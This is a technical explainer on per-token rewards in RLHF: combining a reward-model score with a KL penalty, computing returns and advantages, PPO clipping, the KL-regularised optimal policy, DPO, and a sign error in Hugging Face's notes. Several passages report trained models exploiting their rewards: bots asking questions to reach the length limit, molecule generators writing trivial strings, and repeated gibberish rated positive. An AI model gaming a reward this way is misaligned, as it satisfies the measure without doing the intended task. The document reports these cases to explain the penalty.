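# Per-token rewards in RLHF: combining a reward-model score with a KL penalty, and computing returns and advantages

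## Background: one score per response, one update per token

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's preferences among its answers. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a second network (the reward model) scores each response, and an optimiser adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported an early success in summarising Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained to imitate human summaries, without RLHF.

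The reward model gives one score to a whole response, which may be thousands of tokens long, but the optimiser changes the probability of each token separately. RLHF therefore needs a rule for turning the score into a reward for each token. The usual rule also applies a penalty at each token for drifting from the model that training started with, and most of the technical choices in RLHF concern how to combine this penalty with the score.

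### Generation as a chain of decisions

Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The GPT-2 model used by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had 50,257 of them. Given any stretch of text, a language model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the draw yields a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. Everything after the prompt is the response. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the response and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The probability of the whole response is then a product:

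$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. A language model is a policy in this sense. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$, the action is the next token, and the episode is the response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that, unlike in most other uses of reinforcement learning, the next state is just the old state with the chosen token appended, so all the randomness comes from the policy. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, use a reward that is zero at every token except the end token, where it equals the score of the response. *Hista and Numca* (2026) does the same, and also gives the reward when the length limit cuts a response short.

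*CPGD* (2025) contrasts the token-level process with a coarser, response-level one, in which the state is the prompt alone, the action is the entire response, and the episode ends after one step. Both assign the same probability to the same text, but only the token-level version can distinguish good token choices from bad ones within a response.

### Where the score comes from

People are poor at putting consistent absolute numbers on text. Ziegler and colleagues noticed this in early trials, and found on synthetic tasks that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. So annotators read a prompt with two or more candidate responses and pick the best. The reward model is typically a copy of a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, $R(x,y)$. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of pairwise contests, which converts a difference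 in scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability of the choices annotators made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to every score would not change the probabilities, and the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

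This procedure also explains why the score belongs to complete responses. The annotators compared finished texts, and the loss uses one score per text. The standard implementation, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), takes that score from the last token. The model would also output a number for half a summary, but no comparison in the training data determines what that number should mean. Some reward models do score each step of a chain of reasoning, but they need labels for the steps. The signal is noisy even for complete texts, as the researchers in the summarisation project agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

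### Measuring the distance from the reference model

A policy trained on the score alone can move into text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where a high score is little evidence of quality. To hold it back, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure how far the policy has moved from it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

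$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and here the average is over the policy's responses. The divergence is therefore large when the policy often generates responses that are improbable under the reference model. A response that the policy never generates adds nothing, however probable it is under the reference model.

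The sum covers every possible string, and there are infinitely many. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that for neural language models nobody should expect to compute it exactly. In practice one samples responses from the policy and averages the logarithm inside the sum. (Other sample estimates exist, and the choice among them turns out to matter.) That logarithm splits neatly over tokens. The probability of a response is a product, the logarithm of a product is a sum, and therefore

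$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} k_t, \qquad k_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

The number $k_t$ is the log-ratio of token $t$. Suppose a prompt asks for a very short film review and the policy produces "A fine film" followed by the end token, with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio $k_t$ |
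|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| fine | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| film | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.22 |
| end token | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| whole response | 0.108 | 0.054 | 0.69 |

The policy is twice as likely as the reference model to write this review, so the four log-ratios add up to log 2, or about 0.69. Nearly all of the drift comes from the choice of "fine".

The log-ratio of "film" is negative, although a KL divergence never is, because a single log-ratio is one sample and only the average under the policy has to be non-negative. If the policy's only alternative to "film" at that point were "movie", with probability 0.40 against the reference model's 0.25, then "movie" would have a log-ratio of 0.47, and the average over the two would be 0.6 × (−0.22) + 0.4 × 0.47, or about 0.05. That average is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that position, and it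 can be computed by summing over the vocabulary. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence over whole responses equals the expected sum of these per-position divergences along responses drawn from the policy.

The objective of RLHF subtracts the divergence, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$, from the expected score:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y) - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} k_t\Big]$$

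The expectations are over prompts from the training set and responses from the policy. If the film review scores 1.0 and $\beta$ is 0.1, this sample contributes 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.69, or 0.93. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's responses close to those the reward model was trained on, and to make the policy less likely to collapse onto a single way of answering. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used the penalty in 2026.

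### From the objective to an update

How should the weights change to raise an expected score? The difficulty is that the weights affect the score only through which responses come up, and sampling is not something one can differentiate. The policy gradient gets around this. Leave the penalty aside for a moment and write the expected score for one prompt as $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) R(x,y)$. Its gradient with respect to the weights is $\sum_y R(x,y) \nabla \pi(y \mid x)$. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, that is again an average over the policy's own responses, and the logarithm again splits over tokens:

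$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

Each term $\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in weight space that makes token $y_t$ more probable after that prefix. The simplest way to get per-token updates from one score is to multiply every term by that score, which sets how far to move in each direction. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy.

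Some of the noise is easy to remove. Let every token carry a reward $r_t$, which may be zero. A token cannot affect rewards that came before it, so its weight needs to include only what follows. That quantity is the return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each token of delay. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the score at the end of a 500-token response would add less than 1% of its value to the first token's return. Both early OpenAI papers set $\gamma$ to 1, which means no discounting. Lambert says virtually all RLHF implementations do the same because the score applies to the response as a whole.

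A larger saving comes from subtracting a baseline $b$ from the return. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the token drawn. The proof takes one line, since the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one whatever the weights are:

$$\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_t)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s_t) = b\, \nabla \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_t) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

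The baseline changes the spread of the sampled gradient around that expectation. Suppose a policy has one adjustable weight and chooses between two one-token answers, each with probability one half, where raising the weight favours the first. Let $\nabla \log \pi$ be +0.5 for the first answer and −0.5 for the second, and let their scores be 11 and 10. Without a baseline, the sampled gradient is either +5.5 or −5.0. The mean is 0.25, and each sample differs from it by about twenty times its size. With a baseline of 10.5, the sampled gradient is +0.25 for either answer. Subtracting the baseline also cancels the reward model's arbitrary zero point. The baseline may vary with the state, and Han and Hu point out that it may also use the scores of other, independently sampled responses to the same prompt.

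The natural baseline is the expected return from the current state, which is the value: $V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t]$. The advantage of a token is the expected return after choosing it minus the value before the choice. Since appending a token has only one possible outcome, this reduces to

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose reviews starting with "A" score 0.5 on average, and reviews starting with "A fine" score 0.8. If we ignore the KL penalty, the token "fine" has an advantage of 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3. Training makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely.

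With no discounting and a reward only at the end, the return $G_t$ equals the score at every position. Any difference in credit between tokens must then come from the baseline. The true values are unknown, so a second trained network, the value model, predicts them. Its predictions may be wrong, and practitioners commonly mix them with the sampled returns using generalized advantage estimation.

### Clipped updates, and three models to keep apart

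Sampling responses is slow, so it helps to take several gradient steps on each batch, but after the first step the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. To handle this, both early OpenAI papers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO computes the ratio $\rho_t = \pi(y_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch, and maximises the average over tokens of $\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$, with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. If "fine" had probability 0.40 at sampling time and a positive advantage, its term contributes no gradient once the probability rises above 0.48. If its advantage was negative, the gradient stops once the probability falls below 0.32. Because of the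 minimum, a token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction still gets a gradient that moves it back. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, though a very low score on one task pulled down the second average.

Three versions of the language model are now in play.

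| Model | When its weights change | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Policy $\pi$ | at every gradient step | the model in training |
| Sampling policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | once per batch, when it copies the policy | generates the responses; denominator of PPO's ratio |
| Reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | not during the run | denominator inside the log-ratio $k_t$ |

The last two are easy to mix up, and Lambert warns readers of PPO code about this. The original PPO paper adds to the confusion because it also tests a KL penalty with a coefficient called $\beta$, but measures the divergence from the sampling policy. In the film review, "fine" starts with a PPO ratio of 1 and a log-ratio to the reference model of 0.69. If one gradient step raises its probability from 0.40 to 0.44, the PPO ratio becomes 1.1 and the log-ratio 0.79. When the next batch begins, the updated policy becomes the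 sampling policy, so the PPO ratio returns to 1 while the log-ratio stays at 0.79. Clipping therefore limits movement within a batch, but only the KL penalty counteracts drift from the reference model that builds up over thousands of batches.

The effect of clipping depends on the number of steps per batch. Ziegler and colleagues took four. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from the research institute Ai2, used four for its models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable. With a single step, the ratio is 1 by definition, so clipping has no effect, as Lambert notes, and the KL penalty is the main restraint. In practice, the ratio can still differ from 1. Han and Hu describe how large training systems generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign different probabilities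 to the same token from identical weights.

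## Before 2019: KL control and the policy it aims at

The KL penalty comes from control theory, where it first served a different purpose. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) considers a system that moves at random from state $i$ to state $j$ with a default probability $p_{ij}$. A controller can multiply each default probability by $e^{u_j}$, as long as the new probabilities add up to one. Each state has a penalty, and the controller incurs a further penalty $u_j$ whenever the system moves to state $j$. This second penalty is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the default one, which is the log-ratio $k_t$. Its average is the KL divergence from the default behaviour. Such methods are called KL control.

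Todorov chose this cost because it makes the problem easy to solve. Ordinary decision problems require a search over the actions at every state to find the best one. With the KL cost, calculus gives the best transition probabilities directly, as proportional to $p_{ij}e^{-v(j)}$, where $v(j)$ is the lowest expected total cost from state $j$ onwards. The tests used small grid mazes, and the default was a random walk that nobody needed to preserve. To recover exact shortest paths, Todorov raised the cost of each step from 1 to 50 so that the KL cost hardly mattered.

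### A trained model as the default

The penalty took on its present role when the default became a model trained on data. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. They kept a frozen copy as the reference and used reinforcement learning to improve a second copy. The reward came from hand-written rules of composition, such as staying in key, starting on the tonic and resolving large leaps, with a penalty of 100 for each excessive repetition of a note. For each note, the objective was the rule-based reward divided by a constant $c$, which acts as $\beta$, minus the log-ratio.

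In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes were in excessively repeated stretches, and training cut this to almost zero. Jaques and colleagues also trained a model on the rules alone. The frozen network gave that model's notes a typical probability of about 0.026, or 1 in 38, which is the chance of picking any one of the 38 available actions at random. By this measure, the rules-only model was playing at random. In a listening test, people preferred the penalised models' melodies to the original network's, but the test didn't include the rules-only model, so it can't show that the penalty made the music more pleasant.

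A second experiment, on molecules written as strings of characters, exposed a limit of the penalty. The reward was higher for valid, drug-like molecules that are easy to synthesise. Jaques and colleagues found that a model could exploit it by writing the single letter N or a long chain of carbon atoms, and they added explicit penalties for both. After training, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but a standard measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, because the model favoured simple molecules with many carbon atoms. Carbon was already very probable under the frozen reference model, and a KL penalty offers little protection against an exploit that already has a high probability under that model.

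Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the method to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, training chatbots on a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges between people and earlier bots. The reward combined signs of a good conversation: positive sentiment, long chats, laughter (counted as "ha"s), similarity in meaning between the two speakers, and questions from the bot. Without the KL penalty, a bot learned to ask a question and reach the 30-token limit at every turn, with phrases like "where did you say to me?" Crowd workers rated the fluency of the two unpenalised Q-learning bots at 2.4 to 2.5 out of 7, compared with 3.2 to 3.7 for the three penalised bots.

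The failure probably had two causes. The question reward was easy to exploit, as the researchers acknowledged. The bots also learned entirely from old conversations, and estimates of each word's value tend to be too high for words that are rare in the data and can't be tried out. The penalty helps with both problems, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. The penalised bots did not beat the reference model on rated quality, although they drew more positive reactions from users.

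### The best policy under the penalty

What is a penalised model heading towards? Take one prompt and suppose that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. The policy that maximises the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

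The number $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Put the score inside the logarithm of the penalty, then substitute the definition of $\pi^*$:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}} = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

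The last term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximiser. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered what control theorists had derived.

Suppose that only two film reviews are possible, "A fine film" with a score of 1 and "A dull film" with a score of 0, and that the reference model writes the first 20% of the time.

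| Review | Score | Reference model | Optimum, $\beta$ = 1 | Optimum, $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fine film | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.9998 |
| A dull film | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.0002 |

At $\beta$ = 1, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7, and the dull review remains more likely. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the same lead multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the dull review's probability falls close to zero. Adding a constant to every score has no effect because it cancels in the normalization by $Z$. Two responses with equal scores keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, and a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability.

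The maximum of the objective is $\beta\log Z$, which is 0.30 at $\beta$ = 1 and 0.84 at $\beta$ = 0.1. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) calls this a soft value. The soft value approaches the reference model's average score (here 0.2) as $\beta$ grows and the best available score (here 1) as $\beta$ shrinks toward 0.

At the optimum, the score minus the penalty is the same for every response. At $\beta$ = 1, the fine review has a score of 1 and a log-ratio of 0.70, and the dull review has a score of 0 and a log-ratio of −0.30, so the difference is 0.30 for both. If the difference were higher for one response, making that response more likely would raise the average.

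### The same optimum, token by token

The formula above gives probabilities for whole responses. To find the best token probabilities, extend the soft value to any prefix $s_t$ (the prompt plus the tokens so far):

$$V^*(s_t) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The expectation is over the ways the reference model might finish the response. For the prompt alone, the soft value is $\beta\log Z(x)$. For a complete response, there is nothing left to average over, so the soft value is the score itself.

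Now add up the optimal probabilities of all responses that begin with a given prefix. The total is the prefix's probability under the reference model times $e^{V^*(s_t)/\beta}$, divided by $Z$. The probability of the next token is the total for the longer prefix divided by the total for the shorter one, an argument that *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses. The $Z$ cancels, and taking logarithms gives

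$$\beta k_t = V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the soft advantage of token $t$, the amount by which choosing that token raised the soft value. If individual tokens had their own rewards, the reward for token $t$ would be added to it. At the optimum, the policy therefore differs from the reference model at each token by exactly that token's soft advantage.

To show how the score spreads back to earlier tokens, suppose the reference model follows "A fine" with "film" 75% of the time and "mess" the other 25%, and "A fine mess" scores 0. The other numbers stay the same, and $\beta$ is 1.

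| Token | Soft value before | Soft value after | $\beta k_t$ | Reference model | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| fine | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| film | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| end token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reward model scores the review only at the end token, but that token's probability does not change because the review is already determined by then. Most of the change falls on "fine", which leads to the only review with a positive score. A smaller share falls on "film", which avoids "mess". The soft advantages add up to 0.77, which is the score minus the soft value of the prompt, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once.

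So a score at the end is enough, in principle, to determine the best probability of every token, but only if we know the scores of all possible endings, weighted by their probabilities under the reference model. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) points out that one final score does not determine how to divide the credit among the tokens. Training uses only a small sample of responses and has to estimate the rest, which is why later researchers could disagree about whether to credit whole responses or single tokens.

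The result also shows where training with per-token rewards should converge. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) put the score at the last token and a KL penalty at every token, so a token's ordinary advantage includes the penalty term $-\beta k_t$. At the optimum, this term exactly cancels the soft advantage, so every token has an advantage of zero and the policy gradient is zero.

### Two later restatements

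In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence for each response, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. To make the evidence a proper probability, they assume that no score is above zero. Shifting the two reviews' scores to 0 and −1 meets this condition without changing the optimum. At $\beta$ = 1, the evidence is then 1 for the fine review and 0.37 for the dull one, and Bayes' rule raises the fine review's probability from 20% to 40%, as before.

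Korbak and colleagues mainly argue that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or shares it among several that tie. They stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration, because variety does not itself raise expected reward. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, and point to methods that work about as well and approach a target distribution by minimising a different divergence.

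The Bayesian reading helps separate which distribution one wants from how closely training gets to it. It does not change the objective or its gradient, and it gives little help in choosing $\beta$, which sets how strongly the evidence counts. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers limited guidance on such settings.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applied the token-level result to direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for $\pi^*$ to get the score, $R = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$, and substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry model. The unknown $Z$ cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. DPO's original derivation treated a whole response as one action. *From r to Q* derived the same loss from the soft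 values of prefixes, and concluded that $\beta k_t$ in a DPO-trained model can serve as a measure of credit for token $t$.

They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. In one summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The log-ratios changed mainly at the altered words. They also ran a beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable, because their theory implies that this is a search for high reward. Using five candidates raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, but with more than five the summaries became very long and the win rate dropped.

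The credit result is based on a few examples, and Rafailov and colleagues call it qualitative. DPO's loss contains only sums of log-ratios over whole responses, so the comparisons do not directly determine how much credit each token gets. That depends on how the network generalises from many pairs. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward. Using the log-ratios to assign credit is therefore useful only if training has brought that reward close to what people wanted.

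### What the results assume

The derivations hold only if the policy reaches $\pi^*$ exactly. A real network has limited capacity, and Korbak and colleagues note that it may be unable to represent $\pi^*$. This matters most when $\beta$ is small. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, then as $\beta$ shrinks, $\pi^*$ approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the relative frequencies of all the correct ones unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that a network unable to reproduce this distribution will tend to settle on a few correct answers, since that is the easiest way to avoid wrong ones. The penalised objective can then lead to much the same loss of variety that the penalty was meant to prevent.

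The whole-response formula also requires a discount factor of 1. With $\gamma$ below 1, a token-level optimum still exists, and *Advantage Matching* (2026) writes it in the same form, as the reference probability times the exponential of the soft advantage over $\beta$. But each soft advantage now contains $\gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$ instead of $V^*(s_{t+1})$, so the intermediate values no longer cancel when the advantages are summed over tokens. The sum keeps a term that depends on the number of tokens and the intermediate values, so two responses with equal scores may not keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques and colleagues derived their objective without discounting but trained with $\gamma$ = 0.5 on melodies and 0.95 on molecules.

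## 2019: the score at the last token, a penalty at every token

Jaques and colleagues rewarded their models using hand-written rules and signals computed automatically from the text. At OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues kept the KL penalty but took the score from a reward model trained on people's choices. They also released their code, which combines the score and the penalty into one reward per token. Other developers built on this code, and the PPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library largely follows the structure of the 2019 paper, according to the *TRL documentation*.

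### One number for a whole response

In each comparison, labellers read an excerpt and four possible continuations, and picked the best. The reward model therefore needs a version of the Bradley–Terry formula for four contestants, in which the probability that labellers pick continuation $b$ is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{R(x,y_i)}}$$

A continuation that scores 1 against three that score 0 should win 48% of the time. Adding a constant to all four scores still doesn't change this probability, but the spread of the scores matters, and it can differ between reward models. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, each time with a fresh output layer. To keep the scale steady, they normalised the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference model's responses to the training prompts.

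Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which accompanies a reimplementation of the OpenAI code, explains how that code normalises scores. The code samples responses from the reference model and measures the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their raw scores. It then multiplies every raw score by $1/\sigma$ and adds $-\mu/\sigma$. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, a raw score of 6, which is one standard deviation above the mean, becomes 0.25 × 6 − 0.5 = 1.0. Normalisation also keeps the effect of $\beta$ from depending on the scale of the raw scores. Without it, the same $\beta$ would have only a quarter of the effect in this example, because the raw scores are four times as spread out.

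The reward for a complete response is the normalised score minus the penalty:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R - \beta\,\big[\log\pi - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stand for the probabilities that the two models give to the whole response.

Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It works as an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it is also part of the task, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vividly descriptive, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

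Multiplying out the bracket gives a penalty term of $-\beta\log\pi + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The first part acts as an entropy bonus and rewards variety, because the average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy. The second part rewards text that is probable under the reference model, which an ordinary entropy bonus does not do.

An experiment with an artificial reward shows how much the penalty matters. Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used its log-odds that a text is positive as the score. With no penalty, the policy gave the same continuation in all the samples they printed, for three different excerpts. It included the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They then tried an entropy bonus alone, aiming for an entropy of 30 nats, which over 24 tokens is about as much variety as an even choice among three or four tokens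 at each position. The continuations now differed but were still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly". Both policies had a mean score of about 8, so the classifier rated their text about 99.97% likely to be positive.

This comparison uses only a handful of printed samples, without human ratings. It is still more informative than the earlier one with melodies, because the failure is so complete and the melody listening test left out the unpenalised model. Variety alone did not keep the text readable, so its readability must have come mostly from the pull towards the reference model's language.

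### One reward for each token

The published formula gives a single number per response. The split into tokens is in the released code, which processes a batch in the style tasks as follows:

1. The policy writes a continuation of exactly 24 tokens for each excerpt, and carries on even if it draws the end token.
2. The program cuts the continuation at the first full stop from about the 16th token onwards, and the reward model scores the shortened text. A continuation with no full stop in that range gets a fixed score of −1, one standard deviation below the reference model's average.
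3. The policy and the reference model each supply a log-probability for every generated token. Subtracting the second from the first gives the log-ratio $k_t$.
4. The program multiplies each log-ratio by $-\beta$.
5. It adds the score to the result for the last token.

In symbols, for a response of $T$ tokens:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta k_t & t < T \\ R(x,y) - \beta k_T & t = T \end{cases}$$

Later libraries put the same calculation in a single function. For example, PyTorch's *get_rewards_ppo* takes the scores, the two sets of log-probabilities and the coefficient.

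Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Ziegler and colleagues sampled the continuations at a temperature of 0.7, meaning they divided the network's raw outputs by 0.7 before converting them to probabilities, which makes likely tokens even likelier. The log-probabilities need the same division, or they describe a different distribution from the one that generated the text. When Hugging Face left out this division in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

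Now take a response of four tokens with a score of 1.0 and a $\beta$ of 0.1. The log-ratios are invented:

| Token | Log-ratio $k_t$ | Penalty term $-\beta k_t$ | Score | Reward $r_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Sum | 1.4 | −0.14 | 1.0 | 0.86 |

The sum, 0.86, matches the formula for the whole response, 1.0 − 0.1 × 1.4. Putting the entire penalty at the last token would give the same total. Penalizing each token separately helps because a token's return then excludes the penalties for earlier tokens, which that token could not have affected.

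Token 2 earns a small positive reward because the policy gives it about 82% of the probability that the reference model does, so its log-ratio is negative, like that of "film" in the film review. The penalty term is still zero or negative when averaged over all the tokens the policy might have drawn.

Large positive penalty terms are also rare. Tokens with a log-ratio of $-c$ or lower have at most $e^{-c}$ times their probability under the reference model. Their reference probabilities add up to at most one, so the policy draws such a token with probability at most $e^{-c}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a penalty term of +0.3 or more requires a log-ratio of −3 or lower, which happens in at most 5% of draws. Training also can't increase the total bonus indefinitely by making these tokens more likely. If token 2 becomes more likely, its log-ratio rises, and the bonus disappears once the two models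 give it the same probability.

### Rewards fixed until the next batch

The program calculates the rewards once per batch, from the log-probabilities at sampling time, and keeps them fixed while PPO makes four passes over the batch. The log-ratios therefore stay the same even though the policy changes after every pass. Hugging Face confirms this indirectly in its notes on the code, which say that when a batch is not divided into smaller parts, the rewards need rescaling only once because the rescaled values won't change. Those values would change after the first pass if the log-ratios followed the current policy.

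So the policy in $k_t$ is the sampling policy. In the film review, one gradient step raised the log-ratio of "fine" from 0.69 to 0.79. The penalty is still computed from 0.69 until the next batch, when any new occurrence of "fine" after the same prefix gets a larger penalty. The first batch has no penalty because the policy is still an exact copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero.

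### A missing minus sign

Readers who learn the method from Hugging Face's notes will meet a worked example with the wrong sign. The prompt is "usually" and the response is ", he would", which is three tokens long. After an update, the log-ratios are −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351, and the score is 0.4. The notes give the rewards as $\beta$ times each log-ratio, plus the score at the end. With $\beta$ at 0.15, the two versions are:

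| Token | Log-ratio | Reward as printed | Reward with the minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| , | −0.3315 | −0.050 | 0.050 |
| he | −0.0426 | −0.006 | 0.006 |
| would | 0.6351 | 0.495 | 0.305 |

In the printed version, "would" earns a bonus because it is almost twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model. These rewards would encourage the policy to move away from the reference model, but the term is described in the same passage as a penalty meant to discourage this.

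In *lm-human-preference-details*, the programmer vwxyzjn posted six samples from runs of OpenAI's original code, each with its score, summed log-ratio and total. One has a score of 1.86, a summed log-ratio of 7.88 and a total of 0.68. Subtracting 0.15 × 7.88 from the score gives 0.68, whereas adding it would give 3.04. The other five samples also fit subtraction, up to rounding. The code therefore follows the published formula, and the mistake is only in the printed example.

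The sign error is easy to make because there are two conventions. A program can define the penalty term as $-\beta k_t$ and add it to the score, or define it as $\beta k_t$ and subtract it. Hugging Face uses the second convention when describing the training statistics of its TRL library. Combining the definition from one convention with the operation from the other rewards the policy for drifting from the reference model.

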